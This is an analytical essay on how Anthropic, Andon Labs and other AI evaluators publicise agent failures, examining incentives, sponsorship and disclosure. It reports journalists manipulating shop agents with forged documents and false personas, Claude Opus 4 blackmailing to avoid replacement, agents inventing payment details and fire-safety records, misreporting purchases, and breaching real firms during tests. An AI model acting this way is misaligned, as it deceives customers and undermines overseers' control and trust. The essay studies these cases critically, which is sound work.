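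The blazer episode started on March 31, 2025, when Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. In the morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that it was April 1, invented a meeting in which security had told it the whole thing was an April Fool's joke, and went back to work.

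Anthropic told both stories humorously in its June 2025 report, with a photograph captioned "The future as a mini-fridge". Claudius also, for a time, told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had made up. That fault would worry a business more, but Anthropic gave it one sentence, while the blazer got its own section. Anthropic did not report how many customers received the false details or whether anyone lost money.

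Andon Labs had already seen a good story draw attention to its work. The founders told Latent Space that almost nobody noticed their simulated vending machine for the first couple of months, until a stranger's tweet about it spread. People remember the benchmark for a Claude model that tried to close its business, found it was still being charged the $2 daily fee, and reported the charge to the FBI as cybercrime. The founders also said they choose projects by asking what would be fun. They thought a real shop would be fun and perhaps scientifically useful, and they pitched it to Anthropic.

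### The newsroom tests

In mid-November 2025 Anthropic asked Joanna Stern, a technology columnist at the *Wall Street Journal*, whether her newsroom wanted to be the first outsiders to try a newer version of Claudius. In her article, which To Vima republished, she described a cabinet with a fridge and a touch screen but no sensors or locks. Andon Labs built it and Stern stocked it. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that Claudius started with $1,000 and could eventually place orders of up to $80 without approval.

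The first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and was strict while only a handful of people were using it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, persuaded Claudius in more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced two hours of free goods. Rob Barry invented a company rule that soon led it to cut every price to zero again. Claudius bought and gave away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and told one journalist that it had left cash for her beside the machine. Stern reported that it had lost more than $1,000 by then. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* gave a smaller loss, perhaps because the newsroom returned the PlayStation.

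After a week Anthropic sent in a second version, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash. It held out for a while, until Long showed it a forged document stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation meant to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the *Journal*'s staff, along with minutes of a board meeting that had suspended Cash's powers. Both agents gave in and made everything free again.

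Stern thought the trial was a complete disaster. Logan Graham, whose team at Anthropic attacks its models to find weaknesses, praised the reporters' eloquence, treated each failure as something to fix, and told Stern that earlier models would have done far worse. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the conversations had grown too long for Claudius to keep track of its goals. Graham also said that the model in the newsroom had fewer guardrails than the Claude that customers use. All of this may be true, but it also suits a company selling the model, because buyers can credit Claude with the progress and blame the failures on a special version that they would never be sold.

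Fortune's *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine for our Trip to Arizona* (2026) presents the second newsroom test as the magazine's own idea. Fortune's staff asked Vendo, the Andon Labs agent, to buy supplies for the magazine's upcoming conference for chief operating officers, where Petersson would speak. They also tried to make the agent fail. Vendo refused to buy firearms, marijuana and edible insects, and it rejected a letter on hotel letterhead that an editor had forged with Claude's help. It did worse at buying the supplies: it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference. Petersson told Lichtenberg that the agent was really good at a single task but got overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

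Neither Stern nor Fortune reported who paid for the stock or the use of the model. WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025) reported that Anthropic had lent the *Journal* the machine.

Anthropic proposed the *Journal* test and its partner supplied the equipment, but later accounts made the test sound more independent. WBUR described it as an experiment that Stern had piloted, and Landymore wrote that the *Journal* had imitated Anthropic's experiment. The reporters had an important freedom to wreck the business and write what they liked, but Anthropic had picked the testers and the task.

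### Why admitting a fault can help

In 1966 the psychologists Elliot Aronson, Ben Willerman and Joanne Floyd played each of 48 male students in Minnesota one of four recordings of a man trying out for a quiz team. The man answered either 92% or 30% of the questions correctly, and in one version of each performance he then spilled coffee over his suit. The spill raised the strong candidate's average likeability score from 20.8 to 30.2 and cut the weak candidate's from 17.8 to −2.5.

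So the blunder helped only a man who had already shown ability, and it was unrelated to that ability. Anthropic meets the first condition, because businesses were already paying for Claude to write code when Claudius opened its shop. The blazer incident comes close to meeting the second, since hardly anyone would ask a language model to deliver a parcel. Selling stock below cost doesn't meet it, because that was a failure at Claudius's job. The students were also rating how much they liked a stranger, which doesn't show whether they would hire him.

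Some evidence suggests that people respond to machines in a similar way. Nicole Mirnig and colleagues reported in 2017 that people liked a small robot better when it made mistakes than when it worked perfectly, and did not rate it as less intelligent. In Dietvorst's forecasting experiments, however, people relied less on an algorithm after watching it err. These results suggest that Claudius could have made people fonder of Claude without making them more willing to let it handle their money.

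Lawyers use a tactic called stealing thunder, revealing damaging facts about their own side before the other side can. Kipling Williams and colleagues tested it on mock jurors in 1993, with 257 students in one study and 148 in another, and found that bad news did less damage when the side it hurt disclosed it first. A decade later, Laura Arpan and Donnalyn Pompper tested the tactic on journalists, who found a company's spokespeople more credible when the company broke the bad news itself, but also became more interested in the story.

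Project Vend is only partly a case of stealing thunder. The tactic works against someone who is about to reveal the news, and although Anthropic's staff could have leaked the blazer story, there is no sign that anyone was going to. Arpan and Pompper's result fits better, because a company that wants coverage gains from both effects. Critics may be able to reduce the benefit. In a 2003 study by Lara Dolnik and colleagues, the tactic stopped working once the opposing lawyer told jurors about it. An article like Ploum's, which told readers that the *Journal* story was an advertisement, might have the same effect.

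Advertisers also admit drawbacks on purpose. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis combined experiments that compared these "two-sided" advertisements with ones that mentioned only strengths. On average, admitting a drawback made the advertiser more credible and modestly improved people's opinion of the brand and their intention to buy. The effect depended on how much the advertiser admitted, how important the drawback was, and whether the admission seemed voluntary. Anthropic's admissions were voluntary, and Claudius's pricing was unimportant to a customer who wanted help with code, though it would matter a great deal to one who wanted an agent to negotiate with suppliers.

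A drawback can help if it implies a strength. Cornelia Pechmann found in 1992 that an advertisement could gain by admitting that an ice cream was high in calories, because people expect rich ice cream to be fattening. Anthropic's suspicion that it had trained Claude to be too helpful for business works the same way, because anyone looking for a helpful assistant could take it as a recommendation. Andon Labs gave the same diagnosis in its Safety Report. The diagnosis is probably right, but it doesn't make the false payment account look like a strength.

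### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, popularised the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay to describe criticism that feeds on the hype it claims to oppose. For example, a company boasts that its software can control what people do, and a critic warns of the danger without checking whether the boast is true. The critic gets a frightening subject, but the company also benefits because even an opponent says that its product works.

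Most of the mockery of Claudius came from writers who doubted the product, so it was not criti-hype. Al-Sibai rejected Anthropic's description of the first shop as close to success, and Wilkins said it was a fantasy that an AI would make anybody a lot of money. Some coverage made Claude look worse than it was. Wilkins' article presented the newsroom agent as Anthropic's latest model, although the agent was running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then about nine months old, when it gave away the PlayStation. Landymore wrote that it gave away "loads" of PlayStations, but it gave away only one.

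The term fits better when someone reads a malfunction as a sign of hidden power. Vendo's refusal to terminate itself may have been just a shopping agent rightly ignoring a customer's order, but Petersson wondered aloud about a self-preservation instinct, and Lichtenberg wrote that the moment had given him visible pause. Anthropic's heading for the blazer episode, "Identity crisis", is a milder example, since it implies that the software had an identity. Anthropic is more careful in the text below the heading, where it warns against predicting an economy full of such crises from one example.

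Readers may also accept a forecast in a funny story that they would dispute in a sales pitch. In July 2026 the payments news site PYMNTS retold the stories of the cubes, the fish and the wine in *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons*. It presented them as lessons for "agentic commerce", in which software buys and sells on people's behalf, and suggested that this future might be useful, efficient and occasionally weird. Stern doubted that Claudius would make money soon, but thought that having and accepting AI colleagues seemed closer. Stern and PYMNTS both joke about how badly the agent did its job while assuming that agents will have such jobs.

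### Failure followed by improvement

A failure is more useful to a developer if a success follows it. Project Vend lost money in its first phase and largely stopped losing it in the second, so the second report could show progress against each blunder in the first. It is easy to extrapolate from smaller losses to a profit. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reported that new models and tools had "finally made the AI profitable". Anthropic had been more guarded, and joked in its own report that the business could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

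The *Journal* trial was a harder test of this improvement, because the same reporters attacked both versions within three weeks, and both ended up giving everything away. Anthropic's report is consistent with that result, since the company claimed progress mainly with customers who dealt in good faith. It also referred readers to the *Journal*'s story. Anthropic published the report on December 18, 2025, the same date that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, gives for the newsroom losses. Readers could therefore find an encouraging chart and an account of the losses on the same day.

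The following June, Petersson told an audience of executives that Anthropic's machine was boringly successful after six months, and that after a year he didn't think humans could do much better. Anthropic's chart of the shop's net worth, reproduced in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*, begins on March 13, 2025. More than five months later, at the end of August, Petersson's own company was still reporting that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit. The machine may have improved quickly that autumn, but he still described steadier progress than the two companies had recorded at the time.

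The comedy can also distract from ordinary mistakes. Anthropic's December report quotes a message in which Seymour Cash gives revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The gap should be $12,350.80. Anthropic quoted the message because its tone was absurdly grand for a small fridge ("Build the empire"), and did not comment on the subtraction error. The error is less entertaining than the tone, but a company considering using the agent for its accounts would want to know about it.

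To measure progress properly, Anthropic or Andon Labs could save the attacks that worked, starting with Long's forged minutes, and repeat them on each new model. Vendo's rejection of the forged hotel letter is encouraging, but the two attacks may not be comparable. Long only wanted free snacks, while Petersson's relief that illegal goods were not easy to get suggests that the editor was asking for something Vendo had other reasons to refuse.

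None of this means that Anthropic planned the first failure to promote the recovery. It also reports other experiments in phases, including one that began well. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an August 2025 test in which Anthropic employees with access to Claude got more done with a robot dog than colleagues without it. Anthropic published a second phase of that experiment ten months later.

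### Telling strategy from candour

The innocent explanation for publishing failures is that researchers are supposed to report them. If Anthropic had described only its second shop, critics would rightly have accused it of hiding bad results. It published the first shop's losses in June 2025, when it had no success to report alongside them. It also could not have counted on the stories making people like it. WBUR concluded from the newsroom trial that nobody should rush to hire an AI for this work unless they wanted to lose a lot of money, and there is no public evidence that the stories won Anthropic any customers.

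Developers have also disclosed failures that were not funny. Anthropic reported in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced, including in 84% of runs of one version of the test. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations' systems. Some critics regard even the blackmail result as boasting, because a model that schemes sounds powerful. But if funny failures, frightening failures and successes all count as advertising, no disclosure could be evidence against that claim.

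When Andon Labs announced its Safety Report, it opened with a comic failure and followed it with a more dangerous one. The first was an agent's rant in capitals about a "nuclear payment" apocalypse, written during a period when staff had left the agent without an answer for half an hour or more while customers waited for refunds. The second was a passage of reasoning in which another model persuaded itself to make up fire-safety records. The invented records are more dangerous than the rant because somebody might rely on them.

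The most telling evidence would be how operators report failures that are neither funny nor frightening. A company that mainly wanted attention would describe the blazer incident and omit the bookkeeping errors, while a candid one would list every type of failure with its frequency and cost, including how many customers were given a false payment account. It would also help if operators promised before a trial to publish the results by a fixed date, so that they could not wait to see whether the failures were endearing before deciding to publish.

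Anthropic would find it hardest to publish a later phase that used a newer model, went worse than the one before, and had no amusing explanation. The trial of the second version of Claudius at the *Journal* came close, but Anthropic gave it one paragraph in its own report and left Stern to describe what went wrong.

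## How agent evaluation startups earn money and what publicity is worth to them

Anthropic earns its money from Claude, so it could let a newspaper report an awkward story about a vending machine. Andon Labs, which built the machine, has about ten employees, and its main business, according to Sources, is testing models for AI developers before release. Press coverage can help such a small company recruit, raise money and find buyers for new products.

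### From Vectorview to Andon Labs

Lukas Petersson and Emil Fröberg founded the company in 2023 as Vectorview, according to a profile by the conference series AI Engineer. Axel Backlund joined in 2024, and Fröberg stepped down as chief executive but kept his shares. Y Combinator, which funds and coaches new companies, took the startup into its winter 2024 batch. Y Combinator's standard deal at the time was a $500,000 investment, of which $125,000 bought 7% of a company.

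In his essay on AI safety startups, Petersson recalled that his and Backlund's first idea failed, and that three weeks after changing course they were working on something new that brought in revenue. They still hadn't quite found a concrete idea, he wrote, but they had found "a really cool customer we could build stuff for". People in AI safety had made the introductions, and Y Combinator's network led to the second big customer. Some later accounts simplify this beginning, saying that the two started out with the explicit goal of building a "safe autonomous organization".

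Petersson does not name either one. Anthropic may well have been the first, since ZenML's *Long-Running Autonomous Agent Evaluation in Simulated and Real-World Business Environments* says Andon Labs began by working directly with Anthropic on dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something harmful. Andon Labs' examples, translated into French in *Andon Labs lance Pion*, are whether a model could remove its own safeguards or attempt large-scale phishing.

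The founders' biggest worry was that a model might acquire money by running a business on its own, which led them to simulate a vending machine. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, Backlund said they had also considered online businesses. He explained that a new website can go unnoticed, whereas people walk past even a badly run vending machine. Petersson added that everyone knows what a vending machine is, and described informing the public as one of the company's "side quests".

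The simulation also gave Andon Labs results it could show to people who would never order an evaluation. Anyone can read a leaderboard, whereas a confidential report on phishing may reach only the developer that asked for it. In July 2025 Petersson appeared on xAI's livestream for Grok 4, before an audience that a startup could hardly have afforded to buy. Other testers have also built audiences with public rankings. LMArena, for example, has visitors vote on models' answers, and Nof1 had models trade with real money.

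### A small pool of customers

Petersson wrote in his essay that AI safety startups often sell to researchers and governments, so they have few potential customers, and academics don't have much money. Y Combinator tells founders that 100 passionate users are better than a million average ones, assuming the company can expand later, but an evaluator may never find that larger market. Petersson's solution was another Y Combinator maxim, "charge more". He reasoned that customers will haggle before they leave, and that they "have no alternative" because there is so little competition in AI safety.

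That seems only half right for model testing, because a developer can test its own models or order fewer outside tests. Ending the contract also hurts the evaluator more than the developer. If Andon Labs earned all its revenue from five developers in equal shares, losing one would cut that revenue by a fifth. Accountants call this reliance on a few customers "customer concentration". Companies listed in the United States must disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of their revenue, but Andon Labs is private, so it doesn't have to. It could publish its largest customer's share of revenue without naming the customer, which would show readers how much it could lose by offending that customer.

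Investors can keep a startup going while its market is small. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* that Plato, a San Francisco startup, had raised the money to build simulated workplaces where agents learn jobs. Its backers include Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division. Training agents is a different business from evaluating them, but a simulated office can be used for either. If a startup sold the same office for both purposes, its test would be unfair, because models that had practised there would have an advantage.

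Petersson also expects people to pay for AI safety once AI starts causing them problems. Andon Labs therefore has a commercial reason to make agents look both capable and worrying. This incentive is a reason to ask for the evidence behind its warnings, though it doesn't make them false.

### When bond issuers began to pay for their ratings

Finance offers better evidence than AI on what happens when a company pays for its own grade. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's and Standard and Poor's used to earn their money from investors who wanted the ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard and Poor's did the same in 1974.

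In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared Moody's and Standard and Poor's ratings of the same bonds, issued in the years around Standard and Poor's switch to charging issuers. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard and Poor's gave lower ratings on average. After Standard and Poor's started charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

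The comparison with Moody's matters because a stronger economy would have raised both agencies' ratings. Standard and Poor's also became more generous only with issuers likely to pay higher fees and with bonds of lower quality, where it had more reason to be generous. This pattern is hard to explain without the fees, but the study doesn't show that anyone inflated a rating on purpose, or that the earlier, stricter ratings were more accurate.

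For Andon Labs, the study casts more doubt on the private tests than on the vending leaderboard. The simulation calculates a bank balance, which a tester could not easily inflate to please a developer. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the tester decides which tools to give the model, how hard to push it and when to conclude that it can't do the task. A tester could be a little more lenient with a valued customer without noticing. Developers pay for these private tests, not the leaderboard, and outsiders see less of them, whatever the contracts allow an evaluator to publish.

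Andon Labs has repeatedly reported that Claude models form price cartels, even though Anthropic is its closest partner. This is good evidence that the company is willing to embarrass a developer. But the leniency at Standard & Poor's appeared only in averages over many bonds, so a few harsh reports can't rule out similar leniency in the private tests.

More competition among evaluators might make their evaluations less reliable. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. A borrower with a choice of agencies can take its business to a more generous one. Andon Labs has few rivals, which lets it charge more and may also make it easier for the company to report unfavorable results.

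Jiang and his colleagues could measure the bias because two agencies had rated the same bonds. A similar check on AI evaluations would need a second tester, funded by someone other than the developer, to repeat some of the private tests on the same models.

### The cost of Andon Market

The San Francisco shop is a $370,000 commitment, made up of $270,000 in rent and the $100,000 that Andon Labs gave the agent Luna. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Luna's only instructions were to stay under $100,000 and make a profit.

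According to etailment, Luna had a little over $60,000 left after five months. A drop of less than $40,000 would be modest for a new shop with staff, but it probably leaves out a large part of the cost. The table shows the known figures beside an estimate of wages, which assumes two full-time workers earning roughly San Francisco's minimum wage.

| Item | First five months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
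| Rent | $37,500 | $7,500 a month |
| Use of Claude | About $20,000 | Etailment |
| Wages | About $33,000 | Estimate, at $19 an hour |
| Stock, fitting out, insurance and payroll taxes | Unknown | |
| Sales | About $20,000 | Etailment |

Rent, Claude and wages come to about $90,500. Subtracting sales leaves a net cost of $70,500, before the cost of stock. The workers may have had shorter hours than the estimate assumes, but even with half the wage bill, the net cost would be $54,000. Andon Labs is therefore probably paying some of the bills from outside Luna's fund, which would fit Axios's report that the shop's backers cover rent and operations. If nothing changed, the net cost by the end of the lease would be about $508,000 plus the unknown items, and that known portion is roughly the size of Y Combinator's standard investment.

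The early figures were confusing too. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, said the shop had lost about $13,000. Sources also gave $13,000 as the amount Luna had spent. These are quite different results, because a shop that spends $13,000 on stock still has the stock.

Luna calculated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, but it averaged about $130 a day over five months. If Luna's early estimate in Observer of $6,000 to $8,000 a month was right for the first month, the next four averaged $3,000 to $3,500 a month. The opening publicity seems to have attracted people who looked around once and didn't come back, a risk Luna had acknowledged in *On Running a Real Business*.

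Luna also predicted a profit within three months, KTVU reported. The founders thought this unlikely, and the shop did not make a profit in that time. They hope better models will make it profitable before the lease ends, but a new model would have to nearly quadruple sales or cut costs it mostly doesn't control.

### What the coverage buys

The shop did much better as a source of publicity. Business Insider and NBC Bay Area had covered it by April 14, and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) followed on April 23. Fortune, Good Morning America and TIME covered it later. Estimates of such coverage's value are as unreliable for Andon Labs as they were for IBM, so it is more useful to ask what else the money could have bought. Work at Startup's *Founders Associate at Andon Labs (W24)* lists a salary of up to $100,000. Paying one person that much for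 three years would cost $300,000, more than the shop's rent. Few publicists could get a ten-person company into all those outlets for that amount.

However, the coverage probably brought in few evaluation contracts. The most likely customers already knew Andon Labs, which had put vending machines in the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A developer choosing a tester would learn more from the leaderboard or a call to another customer than from a television report.

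Recruitment is a more plausible benefit. Petersson wrote that AI safety has far more researchers and philosophers than people who build companies, and cited his own attempts to hire the latter. The advertisement for the founders' associate describes the Anthropic vending machine as "a huge hit" and "a sensation", credits the Vending-Bench paper with almost a million views, and promises "a front row seat" through the company's collaborations with AI labs. Y Combinator's *Jobs at Andon Labs* repeats most of this for another job.

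The machines were a hit with the public and the staff of AI companies, but they earned little, which neither advertisement mentions. Many of the million views probably came from people who saw a post about the paper and never opened it. Andon Labs requires the associate to have a proven record of interest in AI safety, so it isn't simply hiring anyone who likes the publicity.

Andon Labs also says in the advertisement that it urgently needs to put more agents into the offices of top AI labs. Each machine can be a test site, a news story and a way to meet a customer's staff every day, so it is hard to divide its cost between research and sales, and Andon Labs may not try to.

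Broad publicity becomes more valuable to a company once it has a product to sell to a wide range of customers. On June 1, 2026, Petersson told chief operating officers at Fortune's summit in Arizona that established businesses were in danger from new companies with basically no humans in them, Lichtenberg reported. He acknowledged that the vending machine worked better than the café or the shop. Fifteen weeks later, Andon Labs offered a platform that could run the shadow copies he had advised companies to try.

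### Pion and the change of interest

Andon Labs announced its Pion platform on September 14, after developing it on its own businesses for more than a year. The customer sets a general direction, and an agent called Andonos divides the work among other agents and reports back, according to the Russian article *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026). The agents can use email, a telephone, a web browser, a secure terminal and bank accounts. The customer can step in at any level but doesn't have to.

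On X, the company asked how much Pion could make running other people's companies and invited readers to find out: "Setup is trivial, the agents do the rest." It also admitted that the agents still make mistakes and that the businesses on Pion lose money. The company wrote in its launch text that the best models could run a vending machine profitably by late 2025, but judging by the shop, Pion might lose money running other people's companies.

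Andon Labs said it opened Pion to others for research. It wants more people to experiment with autonomous businesses so that it can learn what models can do, where they fail and how this changes as they improve. Pion is still a research preview, and some teams can get grants to test it. The argument has merit, because a plumbing firm or a language school would expose weaknesses that the staff of AI companies did not.

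Pion could also make Andon Labs more independent of AI developers. If a thousand small firms paid for it, no single customer could take away a fifth of the company's revenue by leaving, and the company could more easily ignore an angry developer. But the income would also give the company a new reason to want good results.

In 2025 Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, told the founders that he could probably get better results from the simulated vending machine than their benchmark showed. Petersson replied that they wanted to measure how close truly powerful agents were, not to get the best performance out of an agent. If a model failed for a silly reason, he said, "then that's information." A Pion customer whose agent orders 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove also learns from the failure, but has to pay for the eggs.

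Andon Labs now has to make agents succeed, and it gains when people believe that they can. Its Safety Report of August 2025 mostly embarrassed the developers whose models had misbehaved. A similar report about businesses on Pion would describe faults in Andon Labs' own product and give an advantage to any rival that kept quiet about its own faults. Andon Labs already has a rival in the same investor's portfolio. Y Combinator's *Pazi* describes a platform where customers create an agent for each job in a company, such as developer or social media manager, and set it a goal.

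The launch is also in tension with the company's original worry about AI that gathers money for its own aims, since Pion gives agents bank accounts. The company responds that autonomous businesses would make goods and services much cheaper, provided that a human controls them and the model behaves as intended. It acknowledges the danger of businesses that nobody controls and calls automated monitoring its top priority.

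In 2025, the automated checks at Andon Labs had clear gaps, and staff also read almost every customer conversation. Ten people can't do that for several hundred outside businesses, some of which would object to strangers reading their messages. Prospective customers should ask what the automated system looks for, who can stop an agent, and how quickly that person would respond at night.

In his essay, Petersson defends taking such risks in general terms. He wrote that "Impact = Magnitude * Direction", meaning that the good a company does depends on how much influence it has and whether it uses that influence well. He thought some people cared so much about direction that they stayed too small to matter, and called this "the easy way out".

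Suppose a small, careful company has a magnitude of 1 and a direction of 1, where a direction of −1 is wholly harmful. If it grows tenfold and its direction slips to 0.5, its impact rises from 1 to 5. If its direction slips to −0.1 instead, its impact falls to −1, and it does as much harm as it once did good. The formula supports growth only if the founders can tell these two cases apart.

They will find magnitude much easier to measure, because they can count revenue, views and businesses on the platform every day. Petersson saw part of the problem, writing that fast growth makes it difficult to hire only people who share the company's aims and means giving votes to investors who put profit first. He also called his preference for magnitude an "uninformed intuition" and asked readers for examples on either side.

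Andon Labs could itself publish the results of every business in the Pion preview, including each one's profit or loss, how many times a person stepped in, and, if it closed, why. If 100 teams tried Pion and five made money, the company could truthfully publicize only those five on its website, but a customer deciding whether to hand over a bank account would also need to know about the other 95.

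## How partnerships between developers and evaluators affect what is reported

Andon Labs can decide alone what to publish about Pion, but in Project Vend its partner, Anthropic, wrote the reports. Partners can change what the public learns without falsifying any numbers. They can choose an easier question, end the experiment after a good week, withhold the logs or cut a paragraph from a draft. An evaluator that hopes for another contract may also cut material without being asked.

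### From the choice of question to the next contract

Andon Labs, the evaluator in Project Vend, seems to have chosen the question. Its founders recalled pitching a real shop to Anthropic, and according to The Cognitive Revolution, they also convinced xAI to host a vending machine. This makes it less likely that Anthropic ordered a test in which it expected to look good. But a developer still influences what is tested by choosing which proposals to accept, and outsiders would not know if Anthropic had rejected a duller or riskier one.

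Whoever controls the model and the length of a test can keep going until the results improve. In a note under one of its charts, Anthropic acknowledges that the two phases of Project Vend weren't cleanly separated, because it changed the set-up throughout. Its chart of profits also combines all the locations, so a profit in San Francisco could hide losses in London. Neither of Anthropic's reports gives an end date planned in advance, so readers can't rule out that it chose one to suit the result, though nothing suggests it did.

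A partner's contributions can also improve a result. Clothius, the agent that designed merchandise, made a profit on some kinds of tungsten cube. Anthropic writes that this became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave the cubes itself. Anthropic doesn't say in the report whether the shop paid for the machine. If Andon Labs paid for it, the evaluator subsidized part of the profit on those cubes.

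Anthropic and Andon Labs probably each hold part of the shop experiment's record. Andon Labs built the software behind the shop, while customers talked to the shop's AI agent, Claudius, in Anthropic's Slack. In its Safety Report, Andon Labs describes occasionally exporting its agents' histories to text files so that another model could search them for misbehavior. Much of a log therefore already exists in readable form, although someone would have to remove the names before publishing it.

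In the Safety Report, Andon Labs also doesn't say which companies hosted the machines, so readers can't tell which incidents happened at Anthropic. They can't infer the host from the business name either, because an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also uses "Vendings and Stuff", the name of Claudius's shop.

A publication review right is a sponsor's contractual right to see, delay or change a report before it appears. A mild version reasonably lets the sponsor correct errors and protect people's privacy, while a strong version lets it stop publication. Outsiders find this kind of influence the hardest to detect because they can't see deleted text.

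Some evidence from medical research suggests that readers rarely learn when a sponsor has control over publication. In 2006, Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues examined the protocols of 44 drug trials that companies had initiated in Denmark in the mid-1990s. Forty of the protocols limited the researchers' right to publish. In 22, the company owned the data, had the right to approve the article, or both. None of the published articles mentioned these limits.

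Anthropic's reports on Project Vend don't say whether Andon Labs could object to a passage, and the Safety Report doesn't say whether any developer saw it before release. The two companies may have had no such rights over each other's work, and if so, the reports could state this in one sentence.

Anthropic wrote both Project Vend reports as "we" and thanked Andon Labs in the acknowledgements. But the people who restocked the fridge and placed the orders worked mainly for Andon Labs, and they were best placed to know how much help the agent needed. Neither report gives the number of interventions. A co-author from Andon Labs might have insisted on including it, or might have preferred to leave it out because the company wants to sell autonomous businesses.

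A partner can also choose when to report. Anthropic did not report on its second phase until December 2025, when it had better figures than Andon Labs had given in August. It may have needed that time to collect them.

An evaluator that hopes to have its contract renewed may let that affect its report, even if the contract is perfect. Andon Labs presents the machine at Anthropic as its first "Safe Autonomous Organization" on its Y Combinator profile. An evaluator that uses a collaboration to promote itself has a reason to criticize its partner less, although Andon Labs still reported the price cartels.

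### The sponsor of FrontierMath

A sponsor can mislead people just by controlling whether its name is disclosed. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it, but the contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing this publicly. Epoch AI asked before the announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI unveiled its o3 model on December 20.

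OpenAI advertised o3 with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, compared with 2.0% for the best earlier model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI added an acknowledgment of OpenAI's support to its paper at about the same time, but did not yet explain what OpenAI had received in return. The arrangement became widely known only in January 2025. Fortune's newsletter covered the criticism on January 21 under the headline *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025).

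Epoch AI then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

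More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for the benchmark, many without knowing about OpenAI's role. The contract was only part of the reason. Epoch AI says it was free to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work but did not do so systematically. An evaluator can therefore leave contributors uninformed even when the sponsor doesn't require it.

Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%, lower than the score OpenAI had reported. The difference doesn't show that OpenAI's score was false, because OpenAI had changed the model since December and may have given it more computing power in its own tests. Because Epoch AI had kept the right to publish its results, buyers could see the lower figure and didn't have to rely on OpenAI's alone.

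Disclosure has since improved. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI's current page on the benchmark, states that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it. In *Our funding*, Epoch AI promises to disclose industry sponsorship and data access agreements, and lists an audit of FrontierMath's data among its 2026 projects with OpenAI. That page identifies Epoch AI's customers and gives sums for most large donations, but it gives none for projects with developers, so readers cannot tell how much money Epoch AI would lose if one of them left.

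### One evaluator and several developers

In 2026, tests involving the security firm Irregular led to unauthorized access to real companies' systems. The tests involved models from several developers, so outsiders can compare how the developers handled similar news.

Anthropic began reviewing its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a separate breach at the AI company Hugging Face. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed since April. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27 and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30, a week after the review began. It promised one redacted transcript within a week and withheld the others to protect the organisations.

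Google's three incidents happened in May. Irregular said it notified the relevant developers in late July, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Google publicly confirmed the incidents on September 18, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. By then Meta had acknowledged a similar case. *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (News, 2026), citing the *Journal*, reports that Google argued its incidents did not warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm.

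Google was judging the importance of its own incident. Its reason isn't absurd, since companies often fix security problems privately and Google did contact the companies concerned, but the public and Irregular's other customers had an interest in knowing that similar faults had affected several developers. Irregular knew about Google's cases for weeks, and there is no sign that it named Google before the newspaper did. It is unclear whether its contract would have allowed it to.

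Sabin calls Irregular a third-party evaluator, while Google's Heather Adkins called it "our training partner". A firm can do both jobs, but if it helps train a model that it later tests, it is partly assessing its own work. A disclosure that describes such a firm only as an "independent evaluator" would omit its role in training.

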